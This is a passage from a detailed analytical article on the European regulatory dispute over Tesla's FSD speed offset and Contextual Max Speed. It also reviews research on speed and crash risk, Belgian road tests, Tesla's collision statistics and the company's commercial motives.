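According to InsideEVs, Tesla answers that the human is ultimately in control. That may determine who pays a speeding fine, but not whether Tesla may offer the function. Regulation 171 covers only systems that a responsible driver supervises, so if the driver's responsibility were enough to permit a default offset, the ban would never apply.

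The scope of the exemption is also disputed for hands-free driving at high speeds. On 16 November, Tesla began requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. ETSC argues that the RDW should not have allowed hands-free driving at such speeds, because Tesla had never asked for an exemption for it.

ETSC says Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro needs no exemption. Mercedes designed the system for the next version of Regulation 171, which will apply in the EU from January 2027. If ETSC is right, a maker can sell advanced driver assistance in Europe without a default offset.

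### The weaker case against Contextual Max Speed

ETSC also wants regulators to reject part of Contextual Max Speed, but it does not claim as clearly that the function breaks Regulation 171. It accepts that a car may work out the speed limit from its surroundings, such as the road's layout, markings and infrastructure. But it asked governments to refuse any version that uses the speed of other vehicles to set the car's maximum or to work out the limit, because speeding drivers are not a reliable guide to what the law allows.

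The regulation gives Tesla more freedom here. The system must try to determine the speed limit, but the rules on speed don't list the evidence it may use. The software could reasonably use the speed of traffic to catch a misread sign. The regulation also requires makers to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic, by adapting to other vehicles "in an appropriate safety-oriented way".

But a car may also follow traffic above a limit that its software treats as correct, which is much harder to defend. The car's maximum speed has to come from the driver or the detected limit, not from the speed of other cars, so Contextual Max Speed seems to need an exemption to do this. If the RDW granted one, the function is lawful in the Netherlands for now, even though ETSC thinks it is unwise. That might explain why ETSC's objection is weaker.

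FSD repeatedly broke 30 km/h limits in a Belgian road test, but ETSC itself notes that the testers used neither the offset nor Contextual Max Speed, so the test does not settle the question either.

### Where the governments stand

The most direct objection has come from the Swedish Transport Administration, which looks after the country's roads and is one of two Swedish agencies dealing with the matter. On 30 April, it wrote to the EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles that letting automated systems systematically exceed speed limits "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation. It asked for the function to be removed and recommended a vote against FSD if the function stayed. Reuters obtained the letter through a freedom of information request, and Claims Journal (2026) carried its story.

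The Swedish Transport Agency, which approves vehicles, represents Sweden in the committee. It raised its concerns with Tesla and the RDW, including in a two-hour meeting on 4 June, but said it was still working out a Swedish position. In June, when the margin was still 50%, a spokesperson for the Transport Administration understood that Sweden would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function. Neither agency seems to have said publicly whether it would accept a 10% margin.

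Denmark and Estonia allow FSD and hold the driver responsible for keeping to the speed limit. An Estonian transport official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern, but that the country had approved FSD because the driver is ultimately responsible. Estonia had not decided how to vote.

Denmark and Estonia can fine a driver who uses the offset to speed, so they think the traffic code still works. The question in the Swedish letter is why an authority should approve a function whose purpose is to break that code. A country could consistently hold both views because they concern different questions, and Estonia more or less does.

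Finland and Norway have also raised concerns about speeding, though Norway, which is not in the EU, has no vote. In June, Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, was still assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. Finland has since recognised the Dutch approval, but Traficom has said that this does not oblige the country to vote in favour.

According to the Romanian article *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa*, Germany made its support conditional on a smaller speed margin and on Tesla dropping the name "Full Self-Driving", which the German authorities considered misleading. Motori Magazine's *UE blocca l'autorizzazione al Full Self‑Driving di Tesla* adds that Germany had reservations about using the system in cities and about the driver's responsibility. Neither Germany nor France has recognised the Dutch approval, but France announced on 4 December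 that it would vote in favour.

### From 50% to 10%

Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November the RDW approved several changes Tesla had requested. The maximum offset fell from 50% to 10%, and it now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. The RDW says the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, will appear on the car's display and in its manual. The changes closely match the two German demands. Tesla formally made the changes itself after regulators objected, as it did with the rolling stop in the United States.

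The reduction makes a real difference on the road:

| Speed limit | Maximum with a 50% offset | Maximum with a 10% offset |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h |

On every road, the offset now lets the car exceed the speed limit by only a fifth as much as before. The RDW nevertheless called the changes minor. It had checked Tesla's implementation and found no adverse or unintended effects.

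The RDW also announced that other speed-related functions are now off by default, but didn't name them. Contextual Max Speed is probably one of them. It isn't clear whether the 10% cap still applies when a driver switches that function on. If it doesn't, a Tesla in fast traffic could still exceed the limit by more than 10%, but if it does, the function can no longer do much for a car that has badly misread a sign.

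The Netherlands sent the committee a revised list on 10 November, and six days later Tesla added earlier warnings for inattentive drivers, measures against misuse and the hands-on rule above 130 km/h. According to a European Commission letter reported by Jakobi, everyone involved still thought the system needed technical changes before the EU could approve it. The member states may therefore vote on a somewhat different system from the one the RDW approved in April.

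### Does 10% answer the legal objection?

ETSC replied on 1 December in its *Q&A* (2026). It argues that 10% is still an offset above the detected limit, and that the reset doesn't help because the driver can set the margin again for the whole journey. ETSC also asked for more than it had in September, when it wanted governments to reject the two speed functions but did not seek a ban on the whole system. In December it asked them not to approve the system at the coming meeting and to remove every margin that allows speeding.

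ETSC is right that the size of the offset does not affect whether it breaches paragraph 5.3.7.4.9. The paragraph sets no threshold below which an offset is acceptable, so if a 50% margin breaches it, a 10% margin does too.

The reset is the best available defence of the November version. If "default" means the value that the car begins with, the default is now zero, and a driver who picks 10% is choosing it for one trip. Tesla could then argue that the driver can no longer set a default. Neither Tesla nor the RDW seems to have made this argument in public.

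The offset still seems to breach the rule about new limits. When a car doing 55 in a 50 zone enters a 30 zone, its maximum must automatically change to the newly detected limit of 30, but with a 10% offset it changes to 33. This rule doesn't contain the word "default", so it seems to apply however long ago the driver chose the offset. ETSC relies on paragraph 5.3.7.4.9, but this neighbouring rule may be harder for Tesla to get around.

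Tesla might also call the 10% a tolerance. Regulation 171 permits "technically reasonable tolerances", for example for speedometer inaccuracy, and 10% isn't far from the error a speedometer can have. But the maker has to declare a tolerance to the authority, and a tolerance compensates for measurement error. Drivers don't choose how inaccurate their speedometer is, and there would be no reason to reset a correction for it to zero at every start.

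ETSC calculates that the offset lets a car reach 132 km/h on motorways where the limit is 120. The regulation forbids the system to assist above the national maximum, even at a speed the driver has set, and in Belgium that maximum is 120. The offset would therefore also break this rule on Belgian motorways, unless the exemption covers this or the software lowers the offset there.

The reduction also weakened the original case for the offset. With a 50% margin, a car that misread a 50 sign as 30 could more or less keep up with traffic, but a 10% margin hardly helps. The smaller offset is surely less dangerous, but it mostly lets people drive a little faster than a limit the car has read correctly.

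So the November changes gave Tesla a somewhat better argument about the word "default" and made the breach smaller, but probably didn't end it. Tesla could end it by dropping the offset and letting drivers set a speed for the road they are on, as the regulation already allows. Alternatively, the EU could exempt the offset explicitly, but it would then need evidence that a car with the function is as safe as one without it.

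Many governments may care more about how far a car exceeds the limit than about the wording of Regulation 171. A driver who sets a 10% margin in a 30 km/h zone exceeds the limit by 3 km/h, and police in many countries allow about that much for measurement error before they fine anyone. A minister can reasonably care less about 33 km/h in that zone than about 45, but that judgement about risk does not change the regulation.

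### The vote on 15 December

The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles has met twice since April without voting. The Commission postponed the committee's next discussion of the system from 1 to 15 December, as ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports. For the first time, the agenda lists a possible vote on the Commission's draft decision to extend the Dutch approval to the whole EU.

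The draft needs the support of at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population, and an abstention doesn't count towards either figure. The twelve states that already allow the system, including the Netherlands, have roughly 29% of the population. If all of them and France voted in favour, the draft would have 13 states with about 44% of the population. Germany has nearly 19%.

These sums don't show how the vote will go, because countries that have recognised the Dutch approval can still vote against extending it, and others, such as France, support the extension without having recognised the approval. ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected, and says the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

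If the committee rejects the extension, the Dutch approval and the national approvals that rest on it would end within six months. By 1 September, more than 70,000 drivers were using the system in the first five countries to allow it, according to Tesla figures cited by ETSC. Tesla would presumably have to switch FSD off in those cars or replace it with a version that complies with Regulation 171. If the committee postpones the vote again, the existing approvals stay in force.

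If the extension passes, owners in countries such as Germany could use FSD without a separate national decision, but they would still have to obey national traffic law. Italy recognised the Dutch approval on 19 November. The Netherlands permits driving with no hands on the wheel while FSD is on, but Italy's transport ministry said this remains illegal in Italy. Likewise, a driver who uses an approved offset to do 55 in a 50 zone would still be speeding.

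A vote in favour could also change the rules for other makers. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that Article 40 would then require the Commission to take immediate steps to adapt the rules to the new technology, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC objects that the committee would in effect be making a major policy decision behind closed doors, with no formal chance for outsiders to comment. It made the same complaint in April in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). An RDW presentation on the procedure describes a public discussion with all stakeholders, but places it after the approval.

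By then, tens of thousands of drivers would be using whatever the committee had approved, so the offset would be harder to take away. On the other hand, the amendments would have to deal openly with paragraph 5.3.7.4.9. To allow a 10% offset for everyone, the EU will have to propose changing that paragraph. Otherwise, other makers will have good reason to ask why Tesla's drivers may set an offset and theirs may not.

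## Does driving above the limit or with the traffic make the road safer or more dangerous?

Research on speed gives little support to the idea that exceeding the limit makes a car safer in towns. The case for keeping up with other traffic is better on fast roads, though its best-known evidence is old and seriously flawed. Nobody appears to have published crash rates broken down by driving profile or speed offset. Any answer therefore has to combine general research on speed with the few measurements of what FSD does on the road.

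### The case for keeping up

When a car holds 50 km/h while everyone else does 60, other drivers close up behind it, brake, and look for a chance to pass. On a road with one lane each way, passing means driving towards oncoming traffic. The slow car may cause this without breaking any rule. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Europe* (2026), an otherwise enthusiastic reviewer complained that FSD "drives like an old grandmother", often well under the limit, and tests the patience of drivers behind it.

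Favarò and colleagues (2017) examined 26 crash reports from driverless-car testing in California. About six in ten of the crashes were rear-end collisions, and in nearly all of those a human driver hit the test car. Many happened at low speed near junctions, where the driver behind may have expected the test car to go but it hesitated, so a higher top speed would not have helped.

Ezra Hauer, a Canadian road-safety researcher, quantified the argument about overtaking in 1971. How often a car overtakes or is overtaken depends on how much its speed differs from the rest of the traffic. Suppose traffic in one direction is moving at 60 km/h, with ten cars per kilometre. A car doing 50 falls 10 km behind the others every hour, so 100 cars pass it in that time. A car doing 70 passes 100 cars an hour, while one doing 60 neither overtakes nor is overtaken.

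So the argument supports matching the speed of traffic, and it applies equally against driving faster or slower. It could support the Standard profile, but not a Mad Max profile that weaves through traffic.

### Solomon's curve

Most versions of this argument go back to David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads. In *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964), he compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers involved in crashes with those of about 290,000 drivers using the same rural highways in 11 states. Drivers near the average speed had the fewest crashes per mile, and the rate climbed steeply for both slower and faster drivers, forming a U-shaped curve.

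If the U-shaped curve is right, a car that keeps to the limit while others speed endangers its occupants. But critics soon found two problems with the slow side of the curve.

One reason slow vehicles appear to have a higher crash risk is that some are slowing to turn. A driver who brakes to enter a driveway and gets hit from behind counts as a slow driver, although the danger came from the turn rather than a habit of driving slowly. When West and Dunn (1971) excluded crashes involving turning vehicles from their study of an Indiana highway, much of the extra risk for slow vehicles disappeared.

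The other problem is measurement. Solomon measured the speeds of ordinary traffic, but for the crashed cars he had to rely on estimates by drivers, police and witnesses in accident reports. White and Nelson showed in 1970 that errors in such estimates can produce a U even where none exists. Suppose nearly everybody drives at 60 and every driver has the same risk, but the reports wrongly put some of the crashed cars at 45 and others at 75. Hardly any cars in ordinary traffic go at those speeds, so the few misreported crashes seem to come from a tiny and very dangerous group.

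The economist Charles Lave argued in 1985 that variation in speed, rather than speed itself, causes road deaths. He found that American states with more variation in speed had more deaths, while average speed made little difference. Gary Davis replied in 2002 that comparing whole roads or states can mislead. The correlation can appear even if each driver's risk just rises with speed, because a wider spread of speeds includes more very fast drivers.

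Later researchers measured individual speeds more carefully. For *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997), Kloeden and colleagues went to the scenes of crashes in 60 km/h zones in Adelaide, Australia, in which someone was taken away by ambulance. They reconstructed the speeds of 151 cars from the physical evidence, then measured the speeds of four other cars for each one at the same place, time of day and day of the week. The risk of being in such a crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60. Cars travelling below 60 had no statistically significant increase in risk.

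The same group's 2001 study of rural roads also found no U-shaped relationship between speed and crash risk. A car going 10 km/h faster than average had more than twice the risk of a casualty crash, and a car going 20 km/h faster than average had nearly six times the risk.

Slow cars may well be bumped from behind more often. These studies don't rule that out, because they included only crashes that hurt someone and so would have missed most light bumps. But collisions from behind are usually light because their force depends on the difference between the two speeds. That difference is 5 km/h when a car doing 55 runs into one doing 50, and 55 km/h when it hits a pedestrian.

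On a motorway, a car that misreads a sign and slows to 80 km/h while others are doing 130 puts its occupants and the driver behind in real danger. This is the strongest argument for letting a car take its speed from the traffic, but it is mostly about correcting mistakes and is hard to extend to a quiet street with a limit of 30 km/h.

### What happens when all the traffic speeds up

The main evidence on the other side is the power model. Göran Nilsson, a Swedish researcher, developed it from what happened when Sweden changed its speed limits. In its general form:

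crashes after / crashes before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)^k

Nilsson set the exponent k at 2 for crashes with injuries, 3 for those with serious or fatal injuries, and 4 for fatal ones. A higher speed gives drivers less time to avoid a crash and makes each crash worse, so deaths rise faster than injuries.

Rune Elvik of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics re-estimated the exponents from more than 100 studies in *The Power Model of the Relationship between Speed and Road Safety* (2009). In towns they were lower than Nilsson's, at 1.2 for injury crashes and 3.0 for deaths. If the mean speed in a town rose by 10%, injury crashes would rise by 12% and deaths by 33%. On rural roads and motorways, where Elvik's exponent for deaths is 4.6, the same increase in speed would raise deaths by 55%.

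The town figure for deaths is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 6.5. Elvik later found that an exponential curve often fits the data better, because a given percentage change in speed matters more on a fast road than on a slow one. Both versions give the same direction of effect. Applying either to a 50% increase would be questionable, because speeds changed by that much on hardly any road in the underlying studies.

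### What 10% and 50% mean on the road

For a single car, some of the consequences can be calculated from physics without crash data. The figures below compare the offset that Tesla now allows in Europe with the one it allowed until November. They assume that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s². The travel times are for 10 km at a constant speed.

| Limit and offset | Speed | Extra kinetic energy | Stopping distance | Time for 10 km | Time saved |
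|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, none | 30 km/h | – | 17.5 m | 20 min 0 s | – |
| 30 km/h, 10% | 33 km/h | 21% | 19.8 m | 18 min 11 s | 1 min 49 s |
| 30 km/h, 50% | 45 km/h | 125% | 29.9 m | 13 min 20 s | 6 min 40 s |
| 50 km/h, none | 50 km/h | – | 34.6 m | 12 min 0 s | – |
| 50 km/h, 10% | 55 km/h | 21% | 39.6 m | 10 min 55 s | 1 min 5 s |
| 50 km/h, 50% | 75 km/h | 125% | 62.3 m | 8 min 0 s | 4 min 0 s |

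These savings are the maximum, because driving 10 km through a town involves stops, and a car that reaches a red light sooner just waits longer. Few trips include 10 km of 30 km/h zones. Over one kilometre past a school, the 10% offset saves 11 seconds and the 50% offset saves 40.

Two extra metres of stopping distance can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian. If someone steps out at exactly the distance a car driving at the limit needs to stop, a faster car will hit them, and how badly they are hurt will depend partly on how fast it is still going.

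To turn impact speed into a risk of death, Hussain and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier studies. They estimated that a pedestrian has a 5% chance of dying at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. A curve through the first and last of these points gives the risks in the table:

| Limit and offset | Speed before braking | Speed at impact | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, 10% | 33 km/h | 20 km/h | 2% |
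| 30 km/h, 50% | 45 km/h | 45 km/h | 19% |
| 50 km/h, 10% | 55 km/h | 30 km/h | 5% |
| 50 km/h, 50% | 75 km/h | 71 km/h | 77% |

At 45 km/h, the car reaches the pedestrian before the driver brakes. Software may react faster than a person, but that only partly helps. If the reaction time is half a second and the pedestrian is correspondingly closer, the car with the 50% offset would still hit them at 39 km/h.

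Rosén and Sander (2009) used German crash data and put the risk of death for an adult hit at 50 km/h at about 8%, while the pooled curve gives 29%. But in both, an impact at 50 km/h is between five and six times as deadly as one at 30 km/h.

The example also uses the distance at which speed matters most. Every car in the table would stop for a pedestrian 100 metres away, and even the car at 30 would hit one who stepped out a metre ahead. So the example shows how an offset can turn a near miss into a death, but not how often that would happen.

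### Why one fast car is not the average

The 33% from the power model relates to the mean speed of everyone on a road, so it doesn't mean that an owner who sets a 10% offset is 33% more likely to kill someone.

Suppose 5% of the cars in a town go 10% faster and the rest don't change speed. The mean speed rises by 0.5%, and with Elvik's exponent of 3.0, deaths rise by about 1.5%. The model predicts only the total, not which cars are involved. If the faster cars previously had a 5% share of the deaths and were involved in all the extra ones, their own rate would be about 30% higher. But their earlier share may have been larger or smaller, and some of the extra deaths could come from other drivers misjudging a fast car's approach.

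Studies of individual cars come closer, but they compare drivers who chose different speeds. Someone who does 75 in a 60 zone may also be younger, angrier or more distracted than the driver next to them. FSD doesn't have those traits, but it has its own weaknesses, such as misreading signs, and the human supervising it may be slow to step in. The Adelaide finding that risk doubles with every 5 km/h therefore can't simply be applied to FSD either, though physics gives some reason to expect risk to rise with speed.

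### What FSD did in Belgium

Johanna.be, a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, ran the most detailed independent test of FSD's speed on low-speed streets, driving about 400 km in July 2026. The group's summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), reports that FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested in the Brussels region, where its average speed was 44 km/h.

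Machnig (2026), in *Tesla FSD*, describes tests of one Model 3 in dry weather, with a camera filming the screen and the view ahead. The testers systematically picked 29 sections in Brussels where a 30 km/h stretch, usually near a school, interrupts a 50 km/h road. They drove some sections up to five times, making 59 passes in all, and counted the results by section. FSD broke the limit in 16 of the 29 sections.

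The test ran FSD in its standard mode, with the speed offset at 0% and Contextual Max Speed off. Nobody had set the car to speed, so the speeding in the test was an error.

The camera recorded the car passing 21 signs that mark the start of a 30 km/h zone. The screen briefly showed the correct limit at 15 of them, but the software adopted it only three times. Otherwise the screen kept showing 50, in some cases after showing 30 for a third of a second. Across the Brussels sections, the driver saw a wrong limit about 90% of the time. The report's author suspects that the software reads the zone sign as the end of a restriction.

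Bad signs don't seem to explain it. The team drove seven of the sections again in a Citroën C3 from a car-sharing service. Its ordinary sign reader recognised all seven zone signs and warned the driver about speeding, whereas the Tesla displayed 30 on only one of the seven.

According to Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*, Johanna.be calculated the 44 km/h figure by recording the highest speed FSD reached in each section and averaging those peaks over the sections where it broke the limit. The car therefore spent most of its time below 44 km/h, even in those sections. In properly signed zones with nothing in the way, the share of sections where FSD sped rose to 59% and the average peak to almost 46 km/h.

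The 55% figure also doesn't describe all 30 km/h streets. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones*, 30 km/h has been the default limit across most of the Brussels region since 2021. But the testers chose places where the limit drops from 50, which is where software that is slow to accept a lower limit will do worst. Even if the 29 sections were a random sample, a sample that small would leave a range of about 37% to 72% for the true share. In the ten sections the team tested in Flanders and Wallonia, the car exceeded the limit by less, although the display was wrong just as often.

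Johanna.be, citing the World Health Organization, warns that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. That is probably too high, since the two risk curves above give a ratio of about 3.5. Both estimates show that the higher speed is more dangerous, but they assume that the car doesn't brake before hitting the pedestrian.

The test also included 12 residential streets where children may play in the road and the limit is 20 km/h. FSD exceeded the limit in five, with an average peak of about 26 km/h. On Belgian cycle streets, cars may not exceed 30 km/h or overtake cyclists. FSD showed the wrong limit on all six that the group tried, in some cases 70 km/h. On one of them, 600 metres long, it started to overtake the same cyclist four times, and the driver stopped it each time. Dutch cycle streets have neither rule, Machnig notes, and Belgium's approval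 of FSD is based on the Dutch approval.

The group also found that FSD was careful and polite with pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way before it had to. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reported that the Flemish transport ministry called FSD a learning system and said that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible", although the screen had shown the driver a limit of 50.

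Johanna.be didn't test human drivers on the same streets, so its results don't show whether FSD speeds more than people do. Police in Brussels recorded 739,165 speeding offences in 2025, according to newmobility.news. Of these, 61% were in 30 km/h zones, and 58% of the offenders were less than 10 km/h over the limit. FSD's peak speed averaged 14 km/h over the limit, which would put it above most of them. This comparison is rough, because a speed camera measures a driver's speed at one point, while the testers took the highest speed over a whole section.

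With the 50% offset that owners could still choose in July, the same error would have let the car pass a school at 75 km/h, two and a half times the real limit.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla has far more data than Johanna.be. In early September 2026, it published European figures based on more than 100 million km in five countries. It claimed that cars with FSD on had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas, Auto.cz reports. Tesla also claimed that FSD matches the traffic around it and does not speed excessively.

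Tesla gave regulators an analysis of 680 samples, but it had selected only moments when the car was already above the detected speed limit. The samples therefore can't show how often FSD speeds, and they contain no information about crashes.

For collisions, Tesla compared kilometres driven with FSD to kilometres that its customers drove themselves. Tesla North (2026) gives the counts for the Netherlands from 10 April to 5 June, which Tesla summarised as 3.5 times fewer collisions:

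| Roads | Distance with FSD | Collisions | Distance driven manually | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 16.6 million km | 0 | 158.7 million km | 33 |
| Other roads | 7.0 million km | 3 | 152.9 million km | 109 |

Part of FSD's advantage comes from where people use it. Highways made up 70% of the distance driven with FSD but only 51% of the manual distance, and they have fewer collisions per kilometre than other roads. At the manual collision rate for each type of road, the distance driven with FSD would have led to 8.4 collisions. There were three, so adjusting for road type lowers the ratio of manual to FSD collision rates from 3.5 to 2.8.

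That is still a good result. If FSD's true collision rate were the same as the manual rate, it would have three or fewer collisions only about 3% of the time. But most pedestrians are on roads other than highways, and there FSD had three collisions where it would have had five at the manual rate. With such small numbers, FSD's true rate on those roads could be anywhere from almost 90% below the manual rate to about 75% above it.

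The ratio has also changed as the distance has grown. Thai (2026) reports that in July, Tesla claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions over 65 million km. The September figure was 4.1.

The North American figures in Tesla's evidence dashboard are much larger. Tesla compares FSD with two groups of manually driven Teslas, with and without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Only the first group is a fair comparison, because the second consists mostly of early Model S and Model X cars. Compared with the first group, cars with FSD on had 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50% fewer on the busier streets that Tesla calls urban collectors, and 40% fewer on local streets, the kind of street where 30 km/h zones are common.

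The main weakness, which Tesla acknowledges, is that it could separate the data by road type and period, but not by traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and they may prefer an easy road on a clear afternoon. Local streets accounted for 4% of the miles with FSD on and 11% of the manual miles, so owners evidently do choose where to use it. Tesla asks readers to treat the results as "observational associations", not the findings of a randomised experiment.

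The comparison also favors FSD less when the baseline is European drivers. Tesla writes that FSD in North America has a lower collision rate than manually driven Teslas in Europe for "most" types of road and collision. In one set of these comparisons, the rate with FSD was 13% to 29% lower.

Tesla's European test fleet had no collisions attributed to FSD in about a million miles, but at the Dutch manual rates above, ordinary Tesla owners would have had fewer than one collision over the same distance and mix of roads. Tesla's trained operators also drove almost two million miles in Europe by hand without a collision, so careful drivers could explain both records.

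In June, Reuters reported that Tesla may have used misleading safety data to win European approval, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters : Tesla aurait utilisé des données de sécurité trompeuses* (2026). Auto.cz adds that experts had questioned whether some of Tesla's comparisons were like for like.

How a tester defines failure can matter as much as the amount of data. In fixed-route tests in six European cities, Tesla counted three failures in 652 school-zone tests and three in 199 tests on low-speed residential streets. Yet FSD broke the limit on five of the 12 residential streets in Johanna.be's test. A University of Queensland (2026) team that drove with FSD for 100 days in Australia had to intervene more than 90% of the time at limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those near schools. In one case, the car slowed for a school zone in the evening.

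None of the six cities in Tesla's tests was in Belgium, and the software versions differed, which could explain some of the gap. But Tesla's tests recorded a failure only when the safety driver took over, so a car doing 26 in a 20 zone passed if the driver didn't intervene.

These collision figures combine every setting that owners used, so they can't show how a high offset affects safety, and neither can the RDW's overall verdict. Tesla presumably logs the offset or profile along with the speed, so it could compare the settings. The closest comparison outside Tesla comes from simulation, where StyleDrive's aggressive setting did slightly worse on collisions than its conservative one.

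### Do rolling stops lead to collisions?

There is less research on stop signs than on speed, and little of it covers pedestrians. In the most useful crash study, Retting and colleagues (2003) read about 1,800 police reports of crashes at stop signs in four American cities. Drivers who violated the sign caused about 70% of the crashes, but in roughly two-thirds of those violations, the driver said they had stopped before pulling out in front of someone.

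This gives some support to Brad Templeton's view that a rolling stop at a deserted junction is safe, because crashes usually happen when a driver fails to see or yield to someone. But drivers who didn't stop have an obvious reason to tell the police they did. The crashes were also mostly between cars, at junctions where the cross traffic often had no stop sign, whereas Tesla's rolling-stop function worked only at all-way stops.

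Lovell and Hauer (1986) studied junctions that cities had converted to all-way stops. Injury crashes fell by about 70% and collisions with pedestrians by about 40%. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so at least some of this benefit must remain even when some drivers don't stop fully. Most of the benefit may come from everyone slowing to walking pace, or it may come from the drivers who stop properly. The study can't separate the two effects.

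Some evidence suggests that slowing down helps cyclists by making drivers more likely to look for them. Summala, Pasanen and colleagues (1996) filmed drivers at junctions in Helsinki. Drivers turning right looked left for cars and often failed to look right, where cyclists were coming along a cycle path. Stop signs, speed humps and raised crossings made drivers look right more often, probably because they had more time.

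A Tesla's cameras face every direction, so the car doesn't need extra time to look each way, but the human supervising it does. Slowing from 50 km/h to 9 km/h provides most of that time, and stopping completely adds a little more.

No published study appears to have compared how many pedestrians and cyclists are hit during complete stops and during rolling stops at under 10 km/h. A collision at that speed would rarely kill a healthy adult, though a fall can badly injure an old person. Each of Tesla's rolling stops therefore probably added little danger, and much less than driving at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

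## Why do companies offer driving that bends the rules?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has said publicly that it made its cars more assertive because timid driving was holding up its expansion in San Francisco. Tesla has explained less. Its executives have called the Mad Max profile much-awaited and talked about learning each driver's preferences, but the company doesn't seem to have published its reasons for building rolling stops or profiles that exceed the speed limit. Its well-documented financial incentives suggest some possible motives.

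### Do customers want an assertive car?

Some passengers clearly prefer more assertive driving. Jennifer Jeffries, a San Francisco resident who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown because they weren't agile enough. She once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that she now takes them downtown, although they sometimes pass other vehicles so closely that it startles her.

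In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a car to drive as they do, using 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own, and another student's. The researchers did not tell the students that one style was their own, and they changed the scenery to disguise it.

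On average, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of them failed to identify their own driving, while 80% to 93% preferred whichever style they thought was theirs. So a student who drove aggressively would often choose a gentler style and believe it was their own.

The study was small, and its result is less certain than it sounds. The preference for more defensive driving was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks, a lane change with a fast car approaching and a left turn after a red light. In another task, the students on average chose a style less defensive than their own. The main test treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The simulator didn't move, so the students couldn't feel the braking.

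Still, it fits an older finding, cited by Basu and colleagues, that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. It also suggests that if a company learns a driving style from its customers' own driving, the car may end up more aggressive than those customers like. But FSD owners have to watch the road and can see the speedometer, so their preferences may lie somewhere between a driver's and a passenger's.

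In a newer survey, *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), about 200 people described their own errors and risk-taking at the wheel and said how much they would trust an automated car and how much autonomy they would give it. Self-reported errors and risk-taking correlated weakly with trust (0.12) and practically not at all with autonomy. The results were preliminary, and the survey didn't ask whether people wanted the car to drive assertively. But if risk-takers don't feel differently about automated cars in general, carmakers should be careful about assuming that they want an aggressive one.

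In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), 126 people rated how independently a car's digital assistant should act in various tasks, with higher scores meaning more independence. Giving a weather update averaged 2.77, changing the driving mode 1.73, and overtaking the vehicle ahead 1.48. People apparently wanted more say over how the car drives than over when it gives weather updates. That preference fits poorly with Tesla's plan to infer what drivers want instead of letting them set a maximum speed.

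None of these studies asked people whether they wanted the car to break the law. Tesla also doesn't seem to have published how many owners use each profile, which would be much better evidence than simulator results. It could report, for example, what share of miles owners drive in Mad Max and how many try it once and go back to Standard.

Some owners complain online that Tesla's FSD drives too fast, and others that it drives too slowly. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, relays complaints that Standard drives too fast and that Mad Max sometimes drives below the limit. Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’* argues that Americans often treat speed limits as minimums, but adds that many American drivers want the old speed control back to stop FSD from speeding, or at least to reduce it. Tesla could restore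 that control if it only wanted to give customers what they ask for.

### What Tesla earns from FSD

Tesla sells FSD as a subscription, which costs $99 a month in the United States. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), active subscriptions rose from 0.95 million to 1.48 million in a year. Those figures include one-time purchases and exclude free trials. Tesla listed the increase as one of the reasons its revenue rose.

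The next quarter, active subscriptions rose to 1.75 million, and over 75% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with one, up from 55%, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026). Elon Musk posted that people "are buying FSD with a car attached". For the first time, more than half of the paying customers were on the monthly plan. If half of the 1.75 million pay the American price, they bring in about $1 billion a year, or $260 million a quarter. That is a small share of Tesla's total revenue of over $100 billion, but the company's operating income in the second quarter was only $398 million.

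A monthly subscriber who finds the car too slow can also cancel, while someone who paid thousands of dollars up front might just complain. This gives Tesla a reason to make FSD pleasant to use every day, which for some owners means driving faster. That is only an inference, because Tesla has published nothing linking the profiles to sales or cancellations.

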